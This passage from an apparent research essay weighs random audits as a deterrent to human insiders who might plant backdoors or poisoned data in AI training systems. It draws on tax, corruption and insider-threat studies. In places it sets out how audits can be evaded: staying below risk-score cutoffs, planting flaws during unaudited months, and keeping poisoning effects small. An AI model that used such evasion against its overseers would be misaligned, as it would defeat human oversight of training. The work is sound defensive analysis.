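Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speeding in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced that they would use radar on a certain stretch of motorway during a six-hour window. Drivers on an announced stretch had a 20% to 24% chance of passing a radar, compared with 1% or 2% at other times. When the police were allowed to issue more than twice as many tickets, they announced more radar controls and kept the chance of meeting a radar during each one about the same, as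 the theory recommends. The announcements reduced speeding by 5% to 19% on the two main motorways, depending on the road and the statistical method, so most of the drivers who would have sped still did.

### Displacement to the unaudited group

If a company audits one team heavily, an engineer may be able to move his work elsewhere, which he couldn't do if the groups were defined by a fixed trait such as eye colour. He could ask a friend on another team to submit the change, or request a transfer. Belgian drivers could have avoided speed checks by taking other roads, but Eeckhout and colleagues think few did because those roads were much slower. An insider, by contrast, may be able to switch to another team's code repository with almost no effort.

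An outside recruiter is a worse problem than an angry employee. A foreign intelligence service needs only one person and can choose whom to approach, so if it learns which 100 of 400 people face audits, it can approach one of the other 300. The crackdown theory assumes that each person decides alone whether to offend, which makes reducing the number of undeterred people from 400 to 300 a real gain. That assumption is reasonable for grudges, since nobody selects the angry employee for being unaudited, and he may well belong to the audited group.

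The obvious solution is to group people by what they can change. If the 100 people in the heavily audited group are the only ones who can alter the scoring code or the mix of training data, a recruiter gains much less by approaching someone else. The rest of the company might still be able to do some damage, but an insider can't get the heavily audited group's access just by moving his desk. This only works if the company enforces its access limits, and the ByteDance intern reportedly changed code on someone else's machine.

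Belgian police rotated their announced speed checks from road to road, which Eeckhout and colleagues suspect was for fairness. Rotation is riskier against sabotage because a backdoor planted in a month without heavy audits can stay in the model after they return, whereas a driver who speeds on a day without checks benefits only that day. If a company rotates its heavy audits, they should be look-back audits that also cover work from the months when the team was not heavily audited.

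### Lottery, risk score or both

A pure lottery gives every person or change the same chance of being audited. It is easy to explain, and being selected implies no suspicion, which makes audits easier for innocent people to accept. But it wastes audits when some targets are much more valuable than others, because a spelling correction in a comment is as likely to be audited as a change to the code that loads the training data.

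Auditors can instead rank work by risk and examine whatever scores highest. This makes selection predictable again, because insiders who work out the scoring will keep their changes just below the cutoff. The Cato Institute's brief warns that early results, measured before the people targeted have had time to adapt, are often not enough to judge enforcement. Auditors who find many problems with a risk score in the first month may find few in the twelfth because insiders have learned to avoid it.

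ARMOR selects at random, with probabilities that depend on risk. Those probabilities barely changed when Pita and colleagues varied the share of one of two attacker types between 10% and 90%, so a company might not need to know whether grudges or bribes are the more likely motive for sabotage. It would still need a good idea of which parts of its training system a saboteur could use to do the most harm.

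Combining a weighted draw with a small lottery for everyone seems best for most companies. With 40 audits a month, the company in the example could use 32 to keep 80 people with sensitive access at a 40% chance of audit, and the other eight to give the remaining 320 people a 2.5% chance each. By the deterrence calculation, those eight audits are wasted, and using them this way leaves 20 fewer people at the 40% rate. But it also means nobody can promise a recruit that he will never be audited. The lottery also tests the risk weights, because finding problems in work that everyone considered harmless would show that the weights are wrong.

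### What to announce and what to keep secret

Insiders can respond only to an audit rate they know about, so the company should announce the rate for each group and what happens to people it catches. It should keep the result of each draw secret until the work is finished and nobody can withdraw or clean it up. The Belgian police did something similar when they announced the road and the six-hour window but hid the radar and did not say which direction it would cover.

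Announcing the audit rate can backfire if it is low. Staff who had assumed audits were common would learn that their chance of being audited is only, say, 2%. Keeping the rate vague helps only for a while, because insiders see how often their colleagues are audited and will eventually make a fair guess. A vague policy also makes it easier for managers to cut back on audits unnoticed, which defeats the purpose of committing to a rate.

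Staff also need to trust that the draw is fair. An engineer audited three times in a row may suspect a manager of targeting him, and a dishonest manager could steer the draw away from an accomplice. Von Stengel writes of a "verifiable probability" and a public randomization device, and ordinary cryptography can provide both. At the end of the month, the company numbers all the accepted changes and picks a secret number. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the list and another of the secret number. The fingerprints reveal neither the list nor the number, but they would no longer match if anyone altered either one. The company then waits for a number that nobody can control, such as the result of the next national lottery. A formula published in advance combines that result with the secret number to select which changes to audit.

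Until the audits are over, only the people who hold the secret number can work out which changes were selected. Afterwards the company reveals the number, and anyone with access to the list can repeat the calculation. Nobody could have rigged the selection, because the company fixed the list, the secret number and the formula before the lottery. The procedure does not show that the list was complete, because a manager who wants to protect a change can leave it off. Someone outside his control therefore has to compare the list with the company's record of what its engineers submitted and what its machines ran.

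## What field experiments show about audit rates

A company can use a lottery to choose fairly whose work to audit, but it still has to work out how many audits it needs. The best evidence on that comes from experiments, mostly on taxes and public spending, in which a government or an employer varied the chance of an audit and measured how much people cheated.

### Records the cheat does not control

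*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax office on about 42,800 taxpayers. In 2007, inspectors thoroughly audited a random half without warning and did not audit the other half, whatever their returns contained. The audited taxpayers did not know they were part of a study.

The inspectors found little evasion overall, about 1.8% of reported income. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax office. Taxpayers hid 0.3% of that income and 37% of the income that they alone reported. This self-reported income was only 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion. The 37% is somewhat misleading because self-reported gains and losses nearly cancel out, leaving a small total to divide by. If only positive income is counted, people hid 15.8% of self-reported income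 and 0.2% of income that others also reported.

Dishonesty alone doesn't explain why the self-employed evade more tax. Evasion was 0.9% on self-employment earnings that a client had reported to the tax office, compared with 11.6% on those that only the taxpayer reported. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay mostly because they are unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. The comparison can't prove this, because the reporting rules weren't assigned at random. But the true gap is probably wider, because inspectors are unlikely to find income that left no trace.

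In Denmark, a salaried worker who underreports his wages is almost certain to be caught even if no inspector ever opens his file, because a computer compares every tax return with the employer's figures. In the terms used for insiders, q can be high while the audit rate is close to zero. An AI company could do something similar by automatically comparing the code it approved with the code that ran on every machine, using logs that engineers can't edit. This would reveal an altered library like the one at ByteDance without an audit. The company could save its random audits for matters that no independent record covers, such as why an engineer loosened a data filter.

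### Does the stated audit rate matter?

In 2008 the Danish researchers sent letters to some of the employees in their sample. One group learned that the tax office would certainly audit their next return, and another that it would audit half of their group. A third group got no letter. Everyone had just received a return that the tax office had filled in with information from employers and banks, so the researchers could see who then changed it.

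Among people who received no letter, 13.4% changed their reported net income. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the extra changes increased the tax owed. A letter promising a certain audit had about twice the effect of one giving a 50% chance, as the economic model of crime predicts. The measure is crude because it counts how many people made a correction, not how much income they added. The amounts varied too much to give a clear answer.

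In Uruguay, by contrast, the tax letters raised payments by about 7% regardless of the audit rate stated in them, which ranged from 2% to 25%. Bérgolo and colleagues fitted the standard model to Uruguayan conditions, and their preferred version predicted that each extra percentage point in the audit rate would raise payments by about 4.5%. They measured an effect close to zero and could rule out one above about 0.4%.

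Their evidence is weaker at higher audit rates. In a separate group of firms that the tax office had already picked out as risky, firms told they had a 50% chance of an audit paid roughly 5% more than firms told 25%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real, and it is not much smaller than the effect of the main letters. The Danish and Uruguayan results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because people may respond to the difference between a 50% and a 100% chance of an audit even if they ignore the difference between 5% and 15%.

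Another letter in Uruguay listed the schools, police cars and public housing that the country could afford if people evaded less tax. It didn't mention audits, yet it raised payments by 5.1% in the first year. Some of the effect of the audit letters may therefore come from getting any pointed message from the authorities. But this letter's effect had disappeared by the second year, while the effect of the audit letters seemed to fade more slowly.

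Firms' prior beliefs about audits also make the results harder to interpret. Firms that had received no audit figures put their risk of an audit over three years at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was about 11.7%. Those that had received the figures still guessed 35.2%. This comparison covers only about 500 firms, surveyed nine months after the letters went out. Many answered exactly 50%, which people sometimes do when they have no idea, but without those answers the uninformed firms' average guess was still 34%.

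Firms paid more tax even as their guesses about the chance of an audit fell. An AI company that truthfully announces a low audit rate may therefore weaken deterrence less than the deterrence formula implies, at least among staff who don't work out the odds.

The experiment closest to a realistic audit programme took place in Brazil, where the federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery since 2003. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes the process. The office holds the draw alongside the national lottery, usually picks 60 municipalities at a time, and then randomly selects which of their federally funded projects to inspect. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two on site. The auditors can't add projects of their own. If they find clear signs of corruption elsewhere, they must ask headquarters to issue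 a new inspection order.

In May 2009, Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, estimate that this raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. Litschig and Zamboni found no evidence that health services improved or that officials followed the eligibility rules for cash transfers more closely.

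A one-in-four chance of an audit was evidently enough to change how these officials made purchases. An AI company could audit its most sensitive work at that rate, which makes this result more useful than experiments in which an audit was guaranteed. Its main weakness is that the evidence of corruption came from audits, so officials who used their year's notice to tidy up their paperwork would look the same as officials who had stopped stealing.

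### What remains when an audit is certain

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided that problem by measuring theft independently of the auditors. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with about $8,800 from a national programme. After the villages received their funding but before they started building, he told a random selection of them that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other villages had the usual audit chance of about 4%.

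When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the money was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain to be audited.

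The threat of an audit, rather than the auditors' visits, seems to have had this effect. In some villages the auditors came both during construction and afterwards, and in others they came only afterwards, when it was too late to correct anything. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups of villages.

The size of the effect is less certain. Olken's estimate of how much money was missing depends on how much sand and gravel he assumed builders lose in ordinary work. He calibrated that assumption by building test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything. In most of his analyses the audits cut missing spending by eight or nine percentage points, but in one the reduction was 4.8 points, which could have been chance. Because he compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, the experiment can't show what a rate of 20% would have done.

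Even villages that knew an audit was coming could not account for almost a fifth of the money. Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist tended to have less money missing, so the auditors were doing at least some honest, useful work. They reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly procedural, such as a ledger kept the wrong way or a purchase without proper bids. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole the cement.

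Auditors of AI training will probably have the same difficulty proving intent when a planted flaw looks like a bug. The detection rate in the deterrence formula should therefore count only the cases that auditors can prove well enough for someone to act on. If auditors notice 30% of planted flaws but can prove intent in a third of those, the rate that matters to an insider is closer to 10%.

Consequences also mattered in Indonesia. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main threat was that auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. In audited villages whose heads faced re-election within two years, missing spending fell to around 6%. This result comes from only some of the villages, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

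### What people learn from an audit

Being audited can change what a person expects from the next audit. In Denmark, people audited in 2007 raised their reported income the following year by 2,554 kroner more than unaudited people did. That difference was 45% of the average hidden income the audits had uncovered. Nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income, where people had some room to change their behaviour.

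This is partly because Danish inspectors contacted a taxpayer only if they thought they might find something, so people who had hidden income successfully usually never learned that they had been audited. In the code audits described earlier, however, the reviewer asks an engineer to explain his change. If he has planted a backdoor and the reviewer doesn't find it, he learns that the auditors can miss it and may be bolder next time.

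A company can reduce this problem by never declaring a change clean. It could tell engineers that a change has been audited but stays in the pool for look-back audits. It might also do the first part of every audit without contacting the engineer, and question a few innocent engineers at random so that engineers can infer little from being questioned.

Past audits also affect how likely firms in Uruguay think they are to be audited again. Firms that reported an audit in the previous three years put their risk of a future audit at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the rest. But in laboratory tax games, players often cheat more in the round just after an audit. The economist Luigi Mittone called this the "bomb crater" effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they thought no shell would land in the same place twice. Under a monthly draw, the company should make clear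 that being audited last month does not lower anyone's chance of being audited this month.

Brazil's audit lottery provides evidence on a larger scale, with 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. Because municipalities were chosen at random, Avis and colleagues could compare those facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. The reduction is proportional, so if auditors would otherwise have found 30% of the money diverted, they would have found a little under 28%.

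Mayors also learned from audits of other municipalities. In municipalities with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5%, nearly as much as a mayor's own past audit. Organisations that run audits could use this effect with little effort by telling all staff how many audits took place and what they found, since staff who never see or hear of an audit have little reason to believe audits happen.

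Avis and colleagues think mayors cut corruption mainly because they feared legal trouble. A past audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by 20%, and in their model of mayors' decisions, legal consequences account for 72% of the fall in corruption. In the model, raising either the severity of legal consequences or the perceived audit probability by a tenth would cut corruption by roughly a tenth. The model's estimates depend on its assumptions, while the 8% fall in corruption comes directly from the lottery. However, the 8% figure relies on auditors to measure corruption, so mayors who had learned to hide it would seem to have reformed. The researchers checked for this and did not find evidence of it.

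In Brazil, past audits reduced corruption but not ordinary mismanagement. This is what one would expect if the audits worked by deterrence, since a mayor can decide to stop stealing but can't become competent just by deciding to. Similarly, engineers who fear audits won't necessarily write code with fewer accidental flaws, and as long as those flaws are common, a saboteur can pass off a deliberate one as a mistake.

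According to Avis and colleagues, audit reports published just before an election in Puerto Rico reduced municipal corruption for a while, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds. They point out that Brazil used a lottery to assign audits, so politicians there could not anticipate them. That may explain why the effect lasted longer in Brazil, although the two places differ in many other ways.

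The threat of an audit can also lead people to undo past wrongdoing. The audit letters in Uruguay increased firms' back payments for earlier months by more than a third, though from a low base. If an AI company announced look-back audits, an insider who had planted a backdoor might similarly try to remove it. The company would benefit even if it never identified the insider, and if its records are sound, the removal would leave a trace that auditors could find.

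### How audits change the work

People respond to audits partly by shifting to misconduct that auditors don't check for. The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and inspected roads but did not check who got the jobs. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were about 8 points more likely. These differences are large, given that on average 30% of the households surveyed had someone working on the project.

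Olken tentatively interprets the hiring of relatives as another form of corruption. If officials worried about an audit had hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, they should also have hired more people with many social ties, who are easy to hold to account. He found no clear sign of that. Relatives of officials also tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

Audits can also distort honest work. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compared public buyers in Chile just above and just below a cutoff that affected their chance of an audit. Audits made buyers less likely to hold auctions and more likely to purchase directly from a supplier. Fewer suppliers competed, and more of the contracts went to small, local firms and to existing suppliers.

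Auctions involve more steps than direct purchases, so an auditor with a standard checklist has more to check, even though auctions are supposed to be less prone to corruption. Gerardino and colleagues found that an auction went through more than twice as many checks as a comparable direct purchase, and that auditors found twice as many infractions. Even an honest official who wanted a clean record was therefore better off avoiding auctions. The method compares cases near a cutoff, so the effect may be larger or smaller for buyers far from it.

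The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose a change submitted through full review leaves a design document, test results and a discussion, and auditors check all of these for irregularities, while a quick fix typed directly on a training machine leaves one line in a log. Engineers would soon learn that careful work attracts more criticism than quick fixes, and they would make more changes to the training system by the route that is easiest to abuse. The company could prevent this by counting the lack of a proper record as a finding, or by auditing quick fixes at a higher rate.

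Audits may also discourage colleagues from keeping watch. Olken also tested inviting villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money, in some villages with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but neither version made a clear difference to the total amount missing. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the invitations had a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor a project when they believe a capable authority is already doing it.

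This finding comes from a reanalysis of an experiment with a different main purpose, so it needs confirmation. If it applies to engineers, it is a real drawback of audits. A colleague who notices odd edits on a machine, as someone did at ByteDance, may not mention them if he assumes that the audit team will catch them, even though a team with a 2% audit rate will probably miss them.

### Audits of employees

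The field experiment most like a random audit of staff took place at an American company whose call-centre workers phoned people to ask for donations. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor ran it and published it in 2002. The workers earned more when they recorded more pledges, which tempted them to record pledges nobody had made. The company checked by calling some of the supposed donors back.

The researchers arranged for the company to vary how much of this checking the workers could see. The company also made extra calls that the workers did not know about, to measure how much they really cheated. To the workers, it looked as though management had simply become more or less vigilant.

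Many of the workers cheated more when checks seemed to become rarer, as the economic model predicts, but a substantial share did not respond at all. Those who did respond tended to think that the company treated its staff badly. The experiment did not randomise these attitudes, so resentment might not have caused the cheating, and people who cheat may also look for reasons to dislike their employer. The offence was also minor, and people often left the job. The result is still encouraging in one respect, because audits may have the most influence on the resentful staff whom a security team worries about most.

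Another call-centre experiment varied workers' incentive to cheat rather than how often they were checked. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covers more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to one another made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. This is one of the few field experiments to record sabotage at work, though the sabotage was very different from planting a backdoor. The result suggests that a company that makes its research teams compete for computing power or promotion could be causing some of the sabotage its auditors are hired to find.

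Random inspections of workplaces have also had measurable effects. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that they had not. In the following years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no sign of job losses. However, inspectors also point out hazards, such as unguarded saws, and the study can't separate the effect of this practical help from deterrence. Most of the hazards were also presumably not deliberate.

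Random drug tests resemble audits for sabotage in that both look for something people do on purpose and hide, but the evidence that the tests deter drug use is weak. Workplace studies are hard to interpret because employers often change other rules when they introduce tests, and drug users may look for work elsewhere. The better trials were in American high schools, and their results differ. In a trial with athletes at 11 schools, published in 2007, testing had no effect on drug use in the past month at any of four follow-ups. In a study of 36 schools for the US Department of Education, published in 2010, 16% of students subject to testing said they had recently used a substance covered by the tests, compared with 22% at schools without testing. Both trials relied on students' own reports, and students who fear a test may also be less willing to admit to drug use.

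### Do audits breed resentment?

Employees may see audits as a sign of distrust and respond by doing less for the company. The best-known evidence comes from a laboratory experiment that the economists Falk and Kosfeld published in 2006. One player received some money and decided how much to give up for a second player, who received double that amount. The second player could first set a small minimum or leave the choice open. Most people gave less when the second player set a minimum, and when the minimum was low, players who set one received less than those who trusted their partner.

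Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times, with 476 people in all, and published the results in 2012. They too found that some people gave less when someone controlled them. But the loss was usually smaller than the gain from control, so the original result seems to overstate how often control backfires.

Random audits should be less insulting than this game, in which a particular person decides not to trust you, because a lottery picks who is audited. The Danish audit letters still drew complaints from people who resented being chosen for the study. Kleven and colleagues presume that these were honest taxpayers, since a cheat would not want to attract the tax office's attention.

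If they are right, audits will mostly cause resentment among the people a company least wants to annoy. An honest engineer who has spent two days defending an innocent change may become less willing to report something odd about a colleague, or may leave. The experiments on control measured how generous people were with small sums, so they can't show how often this would happen. They also give no reason to think that a routine audit would turn a loyal engineer into a saboteur. A false accusation might, and companies should treat one as much more serious than an audit.

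### From common offences to rare sabotage

All of these experiments measured offences that many people commit in small amounts, where a small reduction by everyone counts as a success. In Indonesia, the audits reduced missing money across the whole range of villages, from those with the least theft to those with the most, but did not end theft in the worst villages. An official who would have taken 28% of a budget can take 20% instead, whereas an insider must either plant a backdoor or not. The Indonesian results don't indicate whether audits would make him abandon the plan.

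The average effect of audits is also less reassuring when one offender can do most of the harm. A tax office recovers most of its money if nine cheats out of ten pay, but an AI company that deters nine saboteurs out of ten may still release a model with a backdoor. The tenth probably has the most to gain or the best way to avoid detection, so the people audits fail to deter may do more damage on average than those they deter.

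No company could measure how well audits deter sabotage by running the same kind of experiment. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would commit sabotage in a given year and that frequent audits would cut this by 30%, roughly the proportional effect in Indonesia. Researchers would need to follow about 150,000 employees with frequent audits and another 150,000 without them for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Those numbers would be enough only if every act of sabotage were eventually discovered.

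The findings about auditing should carry over to AI training better than the findings about offenders. Auditors at an AI lab, like those in Java, would struggle to turn a suspicious record into proof of intent, and engineers have as much reason as Chilean officials to avoid whatever they could be penalized for under a checklist. These problems come from how people carry out audits, so they don't depend on how common or serious the offence is.

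A company could also test whether audits deter minor offences that are common enough to count. It could vary the audit rate across teams and measure how often people log in to other people's machines or make changes that skip review. If a higher audit rate did not reduce even these offences, it would be hard to believe that it deterred anything worse. If it did reduce them, the company would know that staff had noticed the audits and took them seriously, but not whether audits deter a saboteur, who has good reason to obey every minor rule.

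## Which insiders can be deterred

Researchers can't run experiments on saboteurs, so most of what they know about them comes from collections of past cases. The collection most relevant to AI companies is *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It examines 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders sabotaged computer systems in critical industries and government.

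Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. A particular event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion, came before the attack in 92%. Most of the insiders (86%) had technical jobs, and 62% planned the attack in advance. About 80% had already behaved at work in ways that worried other people. Most organisations noticed the attack only when a system failed or behaved oddly. Investigators usually identified the culprit from system logs, as they did from login records at ByteDance.

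The timing of the attacks matters most for audits, because 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation when they struck. Some had prepared the attack before they left. In October 2008 the American mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed a contract engineer, who hid a destructive program at the end of a legitimate script, below a page of blank lines. The program would have wiped data from the company's servers three months later, but another engineer happened to find it within five days. A court sentenced the contractor to 41 months in prison.

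Dismissal weakens deterrence because it removes much of what an insider has to lose. For an engineer who only wants to wreck something, the threshold is B/L, or 25% if he would gain 1 and lose 4. Suppose his job accounts for 2.5 of the 4. Once he knows he is leaving, he has only 1.5 left to lose, and the threshold rises to 67%. Audits that find 30% of planted flaws might deter him before he learns of his dismissal, if they covered nearly all his work, but not afterwards. A company therefore needs to remove his access before it tells him, and should review his recent changes whether or not they are selected for a random audit.

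### What spies have in common

Sabotage for a foreign government would probably look more like espionage than like most of CERT's cases. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, two-thirds volunteered and 80% received no money. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive, often involving ties to another country.

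This is a reason to doubt that the typical recruit weighs a bribe against a prison sentence. Money may still matter a good deal, since some of these people were probably caught before anyone could pay them.

In Project Slammer, psychologists and investigators working for US intelligence agencies interviewed about 30 people in prison for espionage. According to an interim report from 1990, many had found security easy to get around and thought less of it as a result. They reasoned that if the information were important, someone would have protected it better. A visible audit might have deterred some of them at the start, but an audit that examined their work and missed the crime would have confirmed their low opinion of security.

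### What the collections leave out

All these people were caught, and saboteurs who get caught are unlikely to be typical. If 80 of 100 saboteurs are crude and 20 are careful, and investigators catch half of the crude ones and 5% of the careful ones, a case collection will contain 40 crude saboteurs and one careful one. Careful people would then make up a fifth of the saboteurs but only about 2% of the collection. A researcher who read the files would conclude that saboteurs are mostly angry, impulsive and easy to trace.

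Some known acts of sabotage also have no known culprit. In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, which badly damaged the turbine and shut the reactor down for months. The evidence pointed to an insider, but years later investigators had not publicly identified one. Studies of offenders therefore can't include this person's motive, job or warning signs.

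Companies also hide cases. The 2023 forum post *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, drawing on a RAND literature review, notes that firms fear for their reputation and that most jurisdictions do not require them to report insider incidents. CERT's later collection has more than 700 cases of insider crime, but a larger sample does not correct this bias if the same kinds of case still go unreported.

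People whom audits deter don't appear in case files. If audits stopped nine out of ten would-be saboteurs, the files would cover only the tenth, and audits would look useless.

The warning signs are also less useful than they sound, because the CERT study had no comparison group of employees who never sabotaged anything. If one employee in 1,000 were a saboteur, and 80% of saboteurs and 5% of innocent employees showed worrying behaviour, only about one in 63 of the people showing it would be a saboteur. Such behaviour might justify auditing an employee somewhat more often, but it would be a poor reason to accuse them.

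### Lessons from guarded sites

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites, military bases and other places that had guards and background checks. They chose cases that were instructive, so the guide doesn't show how common each failure is. But it is good evidence that security measures that look sound on paper can fail.

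Insiders know the security measures and work around them. In 1992 an employee of the Luch nuclear institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. The institute's accounting allowed for a small loss in processing, and he took so little at a time that the missing uranium stayed within the allowance. Police caught him by accident when they arrested some neighbours, who were travelling with him, for an unrelated theft. An insider who knows that auditors ignore small dips in a model's test scores could similarly keep the effect of poisoned data small enough to be ignored.

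The guide also warns against assuming that people act on red flags. Before an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, his superiors had seen signs of his extremism and still written him favourable evaluations. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and people who do it often get into trouble. Random audits avoid part of this problem because they can start without an accusation.

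Bunn and Sagan devote another lesson to security rules that people don't follow. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the Energy Department's inspector general found in 2004 that guards had received information about mock attacks before being tested, including which building the attackers would target. The guards could therefore have done well in the tests without being ready for a real attack. Similarly, an AI company that plants fake flaws to measure its auditors' detection rate could overestimate that rate if the auditors learn about the flaws in advance.

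Insiders also conspire with one another. In one database the guide cites, about a tenth of the crimes involved more than one insider. Security planners often assume a single culprit because conspiracies are much harder to stop.

### Grievance, money and carelessness

An aggrieved employee is probably the easiest saboteur to deter, at least until he stops caring about his job. Sabotage gives him satisfaction, or perhaps a larger share of the computing power, but he fears losing his career and the respect of people he knows. In the call-centre experiment, workers who felt badly treated were the ones who responded to changes in checking. A company can also reduce what he gains from sabotage by addressing his grievance. Bunn and Sagan tell organisations to take disgruntlement seriously, and settling a dispute over credit or resources may be easier than raising the audit rate enough to deter someone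 who is furious about it.

The paid recruit most resembles the person in Becker's model. He wants money and fears prison, so a known audit rate should deter him if he believes it. But whoever pays him can raise the offer. If he has 4 to lose, doubling a bribe of 1 raises the chance of being caught needed to deter him to 33%, which audits that find 30% of flaws cannot reach. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that ordinary criminals would pay that much, because tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware or theft. The most likely paymaster is therefore a government, for which money is not the main constraint.

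Insiders can also have mixed motives. A systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, angry about his bonus, resigned in February 2002 and left behind a program that, ten days later, began deleting files on about 1,000 of the firm's computers. He had also bought options that would pay out if the share price fell. The price did not fall enough, and he went to prison for eight years. An auditor looking only for debts or only for grudges would have missed part of his motive.

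The threat of punishment can change careless workers' habits, even though they intend no harm. Leaving a machine unlocked or approving code without reading it saves only a few minutes, so even a modest chance of being audited and reprimanded could discourage it. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* cites data showing that employee error causes more insider incidents than malice does. Fewer careless workers would also mean fewer unlocked machines for a saboteur to use. However, research on security rules finds only a weak link between punishment and compliance, so training or better software might achieve more.

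### The coerced employee

A coerced employee tampers to avoid a loss. Somebody may threaten his relatives abroad or threaten to publish something about him. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told American regulators before its stock market listing that states and competitors could pressure its employees after they were hired (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

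Suppose a blackmailed insider suffers harm C if he refuses to tamper, and loss L if he tampers and is caught, which happens with probability q. Assume also that the blackmailer leaves him alone once he has tried. He then refuses only if qL is greater than C, so q must exceed C/L. If C is larger than L, which seems likely for a serious threat to his family, even certain detection would not deter him. Heavier penalties might deter him in principle, but blackmail victims are unlikely to come forward to a company that threatens to ruin them.

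A safe way to report the threat gives a blackmailed insider a third choice. If the company can protect his family or help him move, it may reduce the harm he faces from coming forward to well below both C and L. Audits also give him an excuse, because he can truthfully tell the blackmailer that a lottery might select his change and that the auditors would then question him. A blackmailer who wants a working backdoor has little use for someone who is likely to be caught, but he may ask for something harder to find.

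### The believer in a cause

Insiders who act on their beliefs may think a model is dangerous, that a rival country deserves to have it, or that the company has betrayed its mission. Some expect to be punished and accept it. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she objected to American policy, and took almost no money. Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency in 2013, revealed his name within days of the first articles about them.

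It may still be possible to deter a believer who does not care about punishment, because he cares about success. A backdoor that auditors find and remove does nothing for his cause. He also has other options, such as resigning in public, going to a regulator or persuading his colleagues. If success is worth B to him and the best of these alternatives is worth W, and he has no fear of punishment, he tampers only when

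(1 − q)B > W

so he stops when q exceeds 1 − W/B. If the alternative is worth 60% as much to him as successful sabotage, a 40% chance of discovery is enough. If it is worth only 10% as much, the threshold is 90%. Credible channels for dissent could therefore do more to deter him than a longer prison sentence. They would not help with someone like Montes, whose aim was to serve another government in secret.

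Sabotage that does immediate damage is harder to deter. An engineer who believes he must stop a training run this week may be willing to destroy it and be arrested. Random audits would do almost nothing to deter him, so the company has to rely on access limits and backups.

### The state and its agent

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity. They rate insiders as moderately likely to do so, partly because prosecution deters some of them. But the two categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee or gets its own agent hired. Anthropic has told regulators that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to do so.

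An agent and the intelligence service that sent him have different things to lose. The agent may fear prison, or he may trust his government to get him out of the country first. By ordering sabotage, the service risks losing someone it spent years placing, who could otherwise keep reporting on research, copying documents and pointing out other possible recruits. His capture may also expose the false references or the front company that got him hired, and with them other agents who used the same route. If investigators work out who sent him, his government faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation, which Banerjee and Aarne see as the main restraint on states.

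Suppose a backdoor is worth 10 to the service and the agent's future reports are worth 15. The service would lose a further 20 if it were identified, but investigators can name the sponsor in only half of cases. It therefore loses 25 on average if the agent is caught, and it should hold back if the chance of capture is above 10/35, or about 29%. With a 30% detection rate, the company would have to audit 95% of the agent's work to reach that threshold. Better auditors would help more than further audits of the same quality.

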